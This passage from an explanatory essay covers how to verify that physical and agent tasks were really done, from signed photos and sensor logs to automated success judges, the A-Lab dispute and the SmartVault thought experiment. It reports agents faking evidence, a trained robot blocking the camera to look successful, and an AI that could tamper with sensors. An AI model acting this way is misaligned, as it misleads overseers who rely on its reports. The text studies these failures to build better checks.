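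A photo's signature is only as trustworthy as the device that makes it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software on an untrusted phone can't verify that the pixels it receives came from the camera, so it will also sign a fake image fed into it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, similarly found that conventional offline cameras can't support high-confidence results and that the signing has to happen in secure hardware. C2PA now includes an assurance level in each signing certificate, so a manager could accept only photos from devices with a high level.

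Signed information is also easily lost, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest. For a news photo found online, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that missing credentials leave the origin unresolved. But a manager who commissions a photo can refuse any file that arrives without a manifest.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, found more serious problems. An attacker could replace a photo's trusted timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS position outside the protected part of the file, which C2PA allows so that people can remove the position for privacy. The researchers inserted a false position, and a checking tool that C2PA had certified displayed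 it without a warning. A manager therefore shouldn't rely on the manifest alone for the time or the place.

Stolen or misused keys can also remain useful after their certificates are revoked. The photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid and another certified tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. Version 2.3 (January 2026) adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but they report that version 2.4 (April) addressed none of their remaining concerns.

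In September 2026, Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the sensor signs the raw pixels before they leave the hardware. Apple's servers later check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result.

The limits on when a photo could have been taken work much like the code on the filter. According to Apple's description, quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), the phone fetches a cryptographic timestamp every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor includes this timestamp in the data it signs, so the photo can't be older than the timestamp. The phone fetches another timestamp after the shot, which sets the latest time the photo could have been taken. On a roof with no reception,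 the two timestamps could be hours apart.

Apple (2026) promises that a photograph is real, came from an iPhone sensor, and was taken in a specific period. It deliberately avoids identifying the photographer or publicly linking photos from the same phone, and the check doesn't use location. This protects people who photograph dangerous events, but it also means the manager can't use the check to tell who took the photo or where. The manager has to identify the place from the serial plate and the task from the handwritten code.

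A camera will also sign a photo of a screen, so the technician could photograph an AI-generated picture of the finished job and every signature would be genuine. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether Apple's fraud checks test for this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the subject was three-dimensional, but only for still images, and the check can't detect that a real filter was installed in the wrong unit.

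### Logs that a skipped job wouldn't leave

Sensors in the equipment can record side effects of the work. Changing an air filter, for example, means stopping the fan and opening the panel, and a switch on the panel can record when it opened and for how long. Such a log is stronger evidence if it would rarely appear when nobody had done the job.

Suppose that 80 of 95 success reports are true, as in the earlier example of the errands, and that the switch records an opening of at least five minutes for 95% of the real filter changes and 10% of the false reports. If the manager accepts only reports with such a record, she will accept 76 true reports and an average of 1.5 false ones. This lowers the false-claim rate from about 16% to 2%, but she will also question four honest technicians.

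The 10% may not last, because a technician who learns about the switch can open the panel and wait. A better log records something that the technician can't easily change without doing the work. Air meets more resistance in a dirty filter, so the pressure drop across the filter is larger. At the same fan speed, the drop might be 200 pascals with the old filter, 70 with a new one and close to zero with an empty slot. A sensor that records the drop continuously can also reveal that a technician removed the new filter after photographing it.

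The pressure log is still inconclusive. A filter fitted backwards may give much the same reading as one fitted correctly, and vacuuming the old filter instead of replacing it could also lower the reading. If the old filter was nearly clean, replacing it may change the reading too little to notice.

### What a signed receipt proves

An AI agent that orders a filter online has no camera on the scene, so its evidence consists of messages. Agents sometimes invent evidence. Guo and colleagues, for example, found agents faking downloads. A receipt signed by the shop can stop an agent from inventing the shop's reply.

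Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose a payment system built around such receipts. An order for a filter would go through it like this:

1. The manager's agent turns the request into digital mandates that record what the manager wants, the items and price, and the permission to pay.
2. The system locks the money in escrow.
3. Another agent places the order with the shop. A notary service takes part in the encrypted connection and produces a receipt for the exact request and reply.
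4. A group of validators checks the receipt. The system combines it with evidence of which agent acted and on whose authority, and calls the result a Proof of Task Execution.
5. If the proof meets conditions fixed in advance, the escrow contract pays the agent. If not, the manager gets a refund.

The notary is necessary because both ends of an encrypted web connection hold the same session keys, so an agent could write its own "order confirmed" message, encrypt it and present it as the shop's. In the TLSNotary protocol, which TessPay uses, the agent and the notary each hold only part of the key during the exchange, so the agent can't forge a reply by itself.

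The receipt proves that the shop's server sent a particular reply to a request. Like a merchant's signed order update, it doesn't show whether the message is true. A shop that is out of stock can still reply "order confirmed", and a receipt for the courier's tracking page would be just as valid if the driver had tapped "delivered" outside the wrong building. The group that defrauded DoorDash entered its false deliveries in the company's own system, so a notary would have certified accurate copies of those records.

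Goenka and colleagues give an order receipt as an example of proof a contract could require. Under such a contract, the escrow would release the money once the shop had accepted the order, before anyone had packed the filter. For transactions above $1,000, they propose extra notaries or evidence from secure hardware. These provide stronger evidence of what the server sent, but no information about the parcel.

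They also accept that yes-or-no proofs could miss partial failures and want to add a program that compares the result with the original request. That program would still compare messages. For the payment to depend on the parcel, the conditions have to include evidence from the place of delivery, such as the building's mailroom scanning the box and confirming its contents.

### The goal and the constraints

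Even perfect evidence of the final state may not be enough, because many tasks also restrict how the work is done. *RobotWorld*, a simulation benchmark by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes these restrictions in its success criteria. It has 84 tasks for robot arms, legged robots, vehicles and drones, and its programs check up to six kinds of evidence, depending on the task.

| Kind of evidence | Example in RobotWorld | Equivalent in the filter change |
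|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | The robot is at the right spot in a kitchen and faces the right way | The filter is fully in its slot, with the arrow towards the fan |
| Object state | The drawer is closed | The panel is shut |
| Contact and motion | The mug rests on the table and the gripper has let go | The filter rests in its rails without support |
| Persistence | A hovering load stays steady for at least the last two seconds | The filter is still there an hour later |
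| Events and order | The robot releases a piano key before pressing it again | The old filter comes out before the new one goes in |
| Path and safety | The car reverses into the space without crossing a boundary | The fan stays off while the panel is open |

The parking task shows why checking the final state isn't enough. A car that ends up perfectly placed in the space has still failed if it drove in forwards or crossed a forbidden line on the way. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the goal and meets every constraint throughout.

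A photo taken afterwards can show that the filter is in place, but not whether the fan was off while the technician reached inside. No later inspection can establish that, so the manager needs someone to record it during the work.

RobotWorld's checkers have access to the simulator's exact state, but they sample it at intervals, so they could miss a brief violation. They also test only the conditions that someone thought to write down.

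Verification also needs a rule for missing evidence. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates tasks for simulated robots and checks each one before use. Every required check returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown". The system accepts a task only if every check passes, and leaves it pending if none fails but some are unknown. The same rule would suit completion reports. If the fan log is missing, the manager doesn't know whether the technician worked safely, even with a good photo of the filter.

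### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

The request "Look after the ventilation" doesn't specify a result that a camera or sensor could check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a rule for such requests called contract-first decomposition. An overseer, human or AI, should delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If checking the outcome would be too subjective, costly or complex, the overseer splits the task and applies the rule again to each part.

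The ventilation work might first split into jobs for the filter, the fan belt and the drain. The filter job then splits into ordering a filter of the right size, getting it to the roof, removing the old one, fitting the new one and closing the panel. The manager can check each step with a receipt, a photo or a sensor reading.

Some work can't be divided into separate checks. A manager may want the lobby to look welcoming, and no list of checks on the chairs and plants can establish whether it does. Checks can also miss faults that appear later. A badly sealed panel may pass every check today and let in rain next winter. Checking the parts separately can also miss a property of the whole, as with the chain of dominoes in RUIBench.

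Tomašev and colleagues accept that subjective tasks can cause disagreement even with precise criteria, and that some errors surface long after the overseer has approved the work. They propose settling disputes afterwards. The worker puts down a deposit before starting, and the task counts as successful unless the overseer challenges it within a fixed period and puts down a matching deposit. If an automatic process can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. An error that emerges after the deadline still lowers the worker's reputation score.

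This is a reasonable answer for the lobby, because the manager can walk in and object, but it is much weaker for the roof. The system treats silence as approval, but a manager who can't see the filter has no grounds for a challenge, and the deadline may pass before the air gets dusty. The panel would have the same problem unless someone had kept evidence or could inspect the filter. Deposits and panels give people a reason to report honestly only if false reports have some chance of being discovered.

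Checking also costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that short, low-risk tasks with predictable results may not justify the full procedure. They worry that poorer users would then have to rely on unchecked work, and propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

### The filter change, worked through

Suppose the manager's AI agent hires a technician to change the filter. As before, the post-condition requires that the filter is the right size, its arrow points towards the fan, and the panel is shut. It now also specifies the unit's serial number and must hold one hour after the technician leaves. The only constraint is that the fan must be off whenever the panel is open.

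The manager's server, not the agent, issues the code and receives the photos and sensor readings directly. Otherwise the agent could report evidence it never received. The technician's phone also supplies a proof of presence.

The costs below are assumptions. The technician's time costs $1 a minute, and the panel switch, fan monitor and pressure sensor cost $200 to install and last for 20 filter changes.

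| Evidence | Cost per change | False report it would still let through |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt for the order | A few cents | The technician has the right filter but leaves it in the van |
| Photo of the old filter in its slot, with the serial plate | $1 | The old filter is still there |
| Photo of the old filter after the technician has cut through it | $1 | The slot is empty |
| One-time code on the frame of the new filter | $1 | The technician writes the code on a filter and never fits it |
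| Signed photo of the new filter in its slot, with the code, arrow and serial plate | $2 | The technician removes the filter after taking the photo |
| Records from the panel switch, fan monitor and pressure sensor | $10 | The filter is the right size but in backwards |

Each item covers something that another misses. Cutting the old filter stops the technician from vacuuming it and putting it back. The photo of the new filter shows the arrow, which the pressure sensor can't detect. The pressure readings over the next hour show whether the filter stayed in place. The fan and panel records are the only evidence about the constraint.

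The whole set of evidence costs about $15 per filter change. That is less than sending a second person to look, which might take an hour and cost $60, but it is expensive for a $20 filter. Leaving out the sensors lowers the cost to about $5, but the manager would then have no evidence that the fan was off, and a technician could photograph the new filter, take it away and sell it.

Some false reports would go undetected even with the full set of evidence. A technician could fit a cheap filter with a copied label, which might look right and give a normal pressure reading. The technician could also hand the phone to an unqualified helper, who would receive the code and take the photos. Checking the helper's face before the job would make this harder, but everyone hired would lose some privacy. And if the manager's records list the wrong unit, all the evidence will be genuine but document the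 wrong job.

Getting around most of these checks takes almost as much work as doing the job properly, because a cheat has to carry a suitable filter to the roof, stop the fan, open the panel, destroy the old filter and put the other one in its place.

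## Automated judges of physical success

The manager can look at the photos from the roof herself and decide whether they show a correctly fitted filter, but a company with a fleet of robots may collect thousands of recordings a day. Developers therefore use success judges, programs that determine from observations whether a task succeeded. Most are vision-language models, which process both images and text.

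### What a judge sees and answers

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) describes an early automated judge. It adapts Flamingo, a general vision-language model, to answer from pictures whether an attempt succeeded. The paper tests the model in a simulated household, on a real robot and on videos that people filmed from their own point of view. In the first two settings, the model handled new wording and changed scenes better than purpose-built programs did. Judging unfamiliar videos of people was harder.

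The judge described in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) receives the instruction, such as "Insert the colourful ring into the central wooden peg", ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, and the last frame from any other camera. Its prompt defines success as finishing the instruction by the end of the attempt, so a dropped object or a wrong placement counts as failure. The model scores the words "true" and "false" as possible answers. Software converts the two scores into a probability of success, and anything above 50% counts as a success. Each verdict takes about a quarter of a second, and the computing costs about $0.19 per thousand verdicts.

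On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev was better at telling successes from failures when it saw frames from during the attempt as well as the final frame. It gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time with those earlier frames and 78% of the time without them.

A person who labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets for Chen found 65 too ambiguous to judge. RoboJev can't answer "unknown", so an overseer would have to set aside verdicts with a probability near 50%.

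### Familiar and unfamiliar robots

RoboJev achieved a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 attempts by the SO-101, a type of robot arm that also appeared in its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside its specialised training, RoboJev scored 78.2%, slightly below the general model it was built from. Its probabilities were also less reliable on these attempts, as the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate grew from about 3 percentage points to 15.

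*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found similar performance across a wider range of robots and tasks. It tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. Judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. None scored above 60% on the hardest set, which involved assembling small parts. Judging whether a filter sits slightly outside its rails would be a similar problem.

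FailBench didn't test the newest models. FailBench and Chen's test both used attempts from a collection called ArmnetBench. The best FailBench judge scored 78% on those attempts, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% in Chen's test using only four frames. The two samples of attempts differ, but newer models are probably much better at judging success. However, GPT-6 Astra was slightly worse than RoboJev at telling success from failure on the unfamiliar robots.

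Published accuracy figures can also mislead. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported that this specialised judge was 80.6% accurate on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 successes and 30 failures, it called 58 of the 60 attempts failures.

General-purpose models tend to make the opposite mistake and accept failures as successes. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty. The judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In other cases the model identified a detail as uncertain and still answered "success". More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this, since the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

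### Writing the criteria first

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency agreement bias. The paper studied it mainly in judges of agents that use websites and desktop software. One agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It put an item in the basket without comparing prices or checking out, but the judge called this a success and wrote a justification.

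Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, splits the judgement in two:

1. The judge receives the task and a picture of the starting state, but nothing from the attempt. It describes how someone would normally do such a task. In the robot version, it predicts how the scene should look at a given moment.
2. In a separate step, the judge receives the attempt and its own description, compares them and gives a verdict.

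For the filter, the judge would have to describe a correctly fitted one before it saw the technician's photos.

The order matters because a model that can already see the attempt tends to write criteria that the attempt meets. Andrade and colleagues tested this on web tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

| Method | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without written criteria | 65% | 90% | 47% |
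| Criteria and verdict in the same step | 66% | 90% | 49% |
| Criteria in a separate, earlier step | 76% | 84% | 71% |

Asking the judge to write criteria made almost no difference unless it had to write them before seeing the attempt. It then also rejected more successful attempts, 16% instead of 10%. Some of these rejections were reasonable. For example, an agent might buy the first item it found without checking any other price, and only by luck get the cheapest. Stronger models gained less because they were less biased to begin with. GPT-5 recognised 78% of failures without the extra step and 87% with it.

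There is much less evidence from robots. A simulated arm had to put a hook in a stand and hang a wrench on it. In some runs, a judge regularly checked the arm's progress and made it replan if it seemed off track. The arm succeeded in 12 of 50 runs (24%) without a judge, 8 of 50 (16%) with an ordinary judge and 16 of 50 (32%) with Self-Grounded Verification. With so few successes, chance could explain the differences.

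### A judge after every step

An engineer can also fix the criteria in advance by writing a post-condition for each action. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in Thea, a system that lets a language model control robots by calling tools. Each tool has a post-condition that the controlling model never sees. Thea calls the judge automatically after every manipulation, so the agent can't skip the check.

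The judge receives only the current camera images and the post-condition, not the agent's reasoning or report. It outputs "success", "failure" or "in progress", along with its evidence and a reason for any failure. After one failed grasp, it reported that the bottle was still on the table and that the robot had stopped too far away. The agent can use this feedback to move closer before trying again.

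Wang and colleagues tested the judge on 90 moments from recordings of three robots: 30 after a success, 30 after a failure and 30 in the middle of a task. Two people labelled each moment after watching the whole recording. The judge agreed with them on 84 of the 90 (93.3%). In all six errors it wrongly reported success, twice after a failure and four times in the middle of a task. Because the sample included only 30 failures, the true rate at which the judge mistakes failures for successes could be as high as about 20%.

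Even an imperfect judge can help a great deal on a task with several steps. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, five steps in a row succeed with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Now suppose the robot repeats a step whenever the judge reports failure, repeating does no harm, and the judge is right 93% of the time about successes and failures alike. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- The step succeeds and the judge accepts it: 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.744.
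- The step fails and the judge accepts it: 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014.
- The judge rejects the attempt, rightly or wrongly, and the robot tries again: 0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.242.

The robot moves on only when the judge accepts an attempt, so the chance that a step succeeds is 0.744 / (1 − 0.242) = 0.98. The chance that five steps all succeed is 0.91.

This calculation allows unlimited retries. Wang and colleagues give a formula for at most *k* attempts. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *α* is the judge's accuracy and *r* is the chance of a rejection, a step ends well with probability

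*pα*(1 − *r*ᵏ) / (1 − *r*).

With *k* = 5, the factor (1 − *r*ᵏ) is 0.999, so the results are still 0.98 for one step and 0.91 for five.

A robot that keeps trying until the judge accepts every step will always end up reporting success. About 9% of those reports would be false, compared with 67% if the robot did the five steps without the judge and always claimed success.

The 0.91 is a calculation, and Wang and colleagues didn't test Thea with its judge switched off. Thea succeeded more often than five other systems on real robots, but those systems differed from it in other ways too.

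Assuming the judge is equally accurate about successes and failures makes little difference. In the test, the judge rejected none of the successes and accepted 6 of the 60 other moments, and those rates give 0.88 for five steps. Whether a retry has a fresh chance of success matters much more. If the filter is too big for the slot, every attempt will fail, and each one gives the judge another chance to accept a failure. Over five attempts, a judge that accepts 7% of failures has a 30% chance of accepting at least one, if its errors are independent.

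Repeating a step also has to be harmless, which it isn't if the step is placing an order.

### The same judge on easy and hard tasks

A judge's "done" verdict, like an agent's "done" report, is less trustworthy when fewer tasks succeed. Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 tasks and correctly identifies 93% of successes and 93% of failures. If 700 tasks succeeded, it marks 651 of those and 21 of the 300 failures as done, so 3% of its "done" verdicts are false. If only 200 succeeded, it marks 186 of those and 56 of the 800 failures as done, so 23% of its "done" verdicts are false.

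Less accurate judges do much worse on hard tasks. The table includes 77%, the best average score on FailBench, and 60%, the best FailBench score on small-part assembly. It again assumes that judges are equally accurate on successes and failures.

| Judge's accuracy | False "done" verdicts when 70% of tasks succeed | False "done" verdicts when 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, every task accepted | 30% | 80% |
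| 60% | 22% | 73% |
| 77% | 11% | 54% |
| 93% | 3% | 23% |

Agreement bias makes these figures worse. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and recognises 64% of failures also has a balanced accuracy of 77%, but when 20% of tasks succeed, 62% of its "done" verdicts are false.

### Choosing between actions before the robot moves

A judge can also help to prevent failures. In Liu, Kwok and colleagues' *RoboVerify* (2026), it compares possible movements before the robot makes one:

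1. A cheap model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proposes five next movements from the same situation, each after taking its own measurements of the scene.
2. Ordinary code calculates where each movement would put the gripper, how far that is from the nearest measured points, and whether the gripper would open or close.
3. A fresh copy of the same model receives the proposals, the camera images and the calculated figures, but not the reasoning behind the proposals. Its instructions are to treat any explanation as an unverified claim. It picks one movement.
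4. The robot carries out that movement, and the process starts again.

If each of the five proposals is independently sound with probability *p*, at least one is sound with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 97% when *p* is 0.5. Choosing at random would still give a sound movement only half the time, so the benefit depends on how well the judge chooses.

Liu and colleagues tested RoboVerify on a real two-armed robot with three tasks: placing a roof block on two cubes, folding a T-shirt, and putting a named object in a basket. With single proposals from the cheap model, the robot succeeded in 5 of 24 trials (20.8%). With RoboVerify, it succeeded in 18 (75.0%), close to the 19 successes with single proposals from the far more expensive GPT-6 Astra. The largest gain was in folding the T-shirt, from 1 success in 8 trials to 7.

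In a larger test in simulation, the robot recovered from 20.0% of earlier failures when it chose among the five proposals at random, 32.5% when the judge chose without the calculated figures, and 44.2% when the judge had them. The figures therefore accounted for about half of the judge's improvement over random choice.

RoboVerify's judge doesn't decide whether the task is finished, so these results can't show how well it would check a completion report.

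### When the judge shares the agent's errors

A judge is most useful when it detects failures that the agent missed. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks and reports 50 of them as failures and 50 as successes. The judge would miss 7 of the 100 failures. If its misses are spread evenly, it would accept three or four of the false reports. But if glare on the camera misled both the agent and the judge, all seven misses could be among the false reports, and the judge would accept 14% of them.

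A judge's accuracy on failures in general, which the Thea test measured, can therefore overstate how many false reports it would catch. In RUIBench, the fresh judge was given only true and false claims, and it caught 70% to 81% of the false ones.

Hiding the agent's account from the judge is an obvious precaution, and both Thea and RoboVerify do this to some extent, but neither study measured how much it helps. It isn't enough to remove agreement bias, because the judges that Andrade and colleagues tested saw the agents' actions and screenshots without the agents' commentary and still accepted many failures.

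Using a judge from a different company than the agent's model may not help much. In the web tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 63% of the failures both of an agent built on an older Gemini model and of one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two agents succeeded about equally often, so the comparison is reasonably fair. When the agent was built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, the judge recognised only 47% of its failures. The judge may make the same mistakes as that agent, but the agent was also more capable, which may have made its failures harder to spot.

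Models with different names can also have learned from the same source. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled about a fifth of RoboJev's original training examples, so RoboJev may have learned some of their mistakes. This could make it a weaker check on a robot that runs GPT-6 Astra. Voting adds little even when judges' errors overlap only partly. In FailBench, the three best judges scored 78% together, while the best scored 76% alone.

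Extra cameras help only if the judge can reconcile what they show. In one FailBench recording, a robot's gripper never closed on some grapes. From one angle the grapes seemed to be in the gripper, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The judge received all three views and answered "success". Cropping the images to the area that shows whether the task succeeded was more useful. It corrected 223 of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, raising its average score by 2.3 percentage points.

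None of these studies compared a judge that uses the agent's own cameras with one that has separate cameras. Research on verification is sparse in general. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents and robots and found only three that explicitly test whether a system can verify outcomes. Sensors other than cameras might help most with the contact failures that are hardest for judges. Four of FailBench's sources include recordings of force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images and the instruction.

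## When sensors and instruments give the wrong answer

Extra sensors can help a judge, but they can also mislead it. In the filter change, the pressure sensor could mislead the manager in three ways. First, the sensor can't distinguish some outcomes, since a filter fitted backwards may give the same reading as one fitted correctly. Second, the manager's software could misinterpret an accurate reading, for example by attributing a low pressure drop to a new filter when the fan was only running slowly. Third, the technician could lower the pressure drop by cutting a hole in the old filter to let air through.

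The remedy depends on why the reading was wrong. If the sensor can't resolve a fact, the manager needs a different sensor. If the software misread the data, someone can reanalyse the same data. If the technician influenced the reading, a new analysis may only confirm the false impression.

### New materials from an automated laboratory

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses AI to choose recipes for inorganic materials and robots to mix, heat and analyse the powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

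The lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which measures how strongly a powder scatters X-rays at each angle. The regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal produces peaks at particular angles, so the pattern helps identify the compound. A neural network estimated which compounds were in the powder and in what proportions. A second program then adjusted a model of those compounds until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible, a method called Rietveld refinement. The lab stopped looking for a recipe once the target seemed to make up more than half of the powder, so a false success would have ended the search.

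Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected that some of the models looked nothing like the measured patterns, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He and other chemists then examined 43 claimed compounds, including two the lab made only after people reground and reheated the samples. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the 43 was new. They found problems in 35 of the 36 compounds the lab had counted as full successes, and several had more than one problem.

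| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The researchers fitted a different structure from the one they had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common problem concerns the order of the atoms. Two metals in a crystal can alternate regularly or share the same positions at random. The A-Lab took its targets from a database of calculated structures, all of them ordered because the calculations can't represent a fraction of an atom. Chemists had often already made the disordered version, so claiming a new compound required showing that its atoms were ordered.

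Some of the X-ray data couldn't have shown whether the atoms were ordered. In a compound of magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, the main sign of order would be a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the scans started at 10. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so even a wider scan would barely show whether their atoms were ordered. Leeman and colleagues think the lab's compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen was a known relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

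Other scans contained the answer, but the analysis missed it. In a compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, an ordered structure would raise one peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak. The lab's model assumed an ordered structure, so it made that peak much higher than it was in the scan, and it left another peak, just above 30 degrees, almost unexplained. Leeman and colleagues propose that the powder was a mixture of known materials.

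They argue that a single score for the quality of the fit can't prevent such errors. A small missing peak may hardly change the score but still rule out the compound. Besides fitting well, the new compound has to explain the pattern better than known materials that the same ingredients could form.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied in 2023 with new evidence for the compounds but accepted that a human could do a better refinement. According to VentureBeat, he said the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

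Dairaghi (2026) reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that a formal correction followed in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, though these aren't the same 36 compounds as in the table. X-rays alone couldn't settle the other four. The researchers also dropped a compound they had mistakenly included in the training data. They explain that "novel" meant new to the lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and the correction replaced "novel" with "inorganic".

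Much of the remaining disagreement is about the post-condition. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the powder contains either an ordered or a partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order affects a material's properties, such as its magnetism. For 13 of the 36 compounds they examined, the only problem they listed was missing evidence of order, so the same powder could count as a success under one definition but not the other.

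A looser definition doesn't justify the 18 very poor fits. For those, the correction may be the better guide to what was in the powder, because the lab's researchers had the original data and outside reviewers checked their new fits, whereas the critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. But a new fit to the same scans can't add information that the scans lacked. Even by the researchers' own count, the X-ray evidence was not enough to support 4 of the lab's 40 success reports (10%).

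Some of the same researchers have since built software that can return several answers. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) tries combinations of known materials, adding one at a time as long as each addition clearly improves the fit. It then lists every combination that fits well, so that a human expert or another instrument can decide between them. An overseer who receives two equally good explanations at least knows that the question is still open. However, *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes unexplained peaks as a persistent bottleneck that forces people to step in.

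### A hand in front of the camera

Unlike a powder, an agent can change through training to suit the camera observing it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from a project with DeepMind. A simulated robot began by moving at random. Occasionally, a person watched two short clips of it and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A program learned to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the robot.

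One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object. The camera recorded this accurately, but a flat image gives little sense of depth, so it looked like a grasp on screen. People preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training reinforced whatever movements produced them, so the robot could learn this without any intention to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

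The case is old and can't show how often a current robot would do the same. The closest recent parallels are the agents in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* and *SOLE-R1*, which learned movements that an automated judge mistook for progress. They benefited from the judge's errors, which isn't quite the same as blocking a camera's view.

### The diamond and the picture

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider what could happen with a much more capable system. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Their thought experiment concerns the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The argument runs as follows:

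1. The owner can see the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI has to choose the actions.
2. Part of the AI is a predictor. It takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show.
3. People rate predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating.
4. Many series of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video.
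5. Some actions would produce a good video without protecting the diamond, for example by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera.
6. Those actions get the same rating as actions that keep the diamond safe.

The ratings therefore reward the AI for the picture and not for the diamond.

The AI won't necessarily tamper with the camera. If locking a door is the easiest way to get a good picture, it will lock the door. Tampering becomes more likely when it is easier than protecting the diamond and the AI's search is powerful enough to find a way. The fifth step also fails if the AI can't affect the camera or anything in front of it. Unlike a robot that fits filters, an agent that only orders them can't touch a pressure sensor on the roof.

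### More sensors, a visit or a question

Adding independent sensors is an obvious response. A second camera to one side would probably have exposed the gripper in OpenAI's experiment. Christiano and colleagues consider independent sensors a sensible precaution but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated AI might fool every sensor. They also think it would be dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is guarding it.

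For today's robots, extra sensors should help a lot if no single action can affect them all. Two cameras that send their images through the same computer offer little protection from an agent that controls the computer. Keeping one sensor out of training also helps, because the agent isn't rewarded for fooling it. But a convincing fake diamond would fool every camera in the vault, including one the AI had never encountered.

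Someone could also open the vault and test the stone. People would then have more than the video to judge by, and if the results fed back into training, the rewards would sometimes depend on the diamond itself. But an inspector arrives after the AI has acted, when the diamond may be gone for good, and a good enough fake might pass the inspector's test too. These limits matter much less for an air filter, because anyone who opens the panel can see whether the filter is the right one, and a mistake is easy to correct.

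A more drastic option is not to build AI systems whose plans nobody can understand. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but worry that such systems may work so well that somebody will build them anyway.

Developers would prefer to question the AI directly. If the predictor correctly predicts that a hacked camera will show a diamond, it must have taken the hacking into account, so the information should be in its internal workings. Developers could train an additional component, which the report calls a reporter, to read those workings and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training examples would come from simple situations where people are sure of the answer.

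But two very different reporters would give the same answers in those simple situations. A "direct translator" would put the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A "human simulator" would answer with what a person watching the video would believe. The two would disagree only when the tampering was good enough to fool a person, and people can't reliably label those examples.

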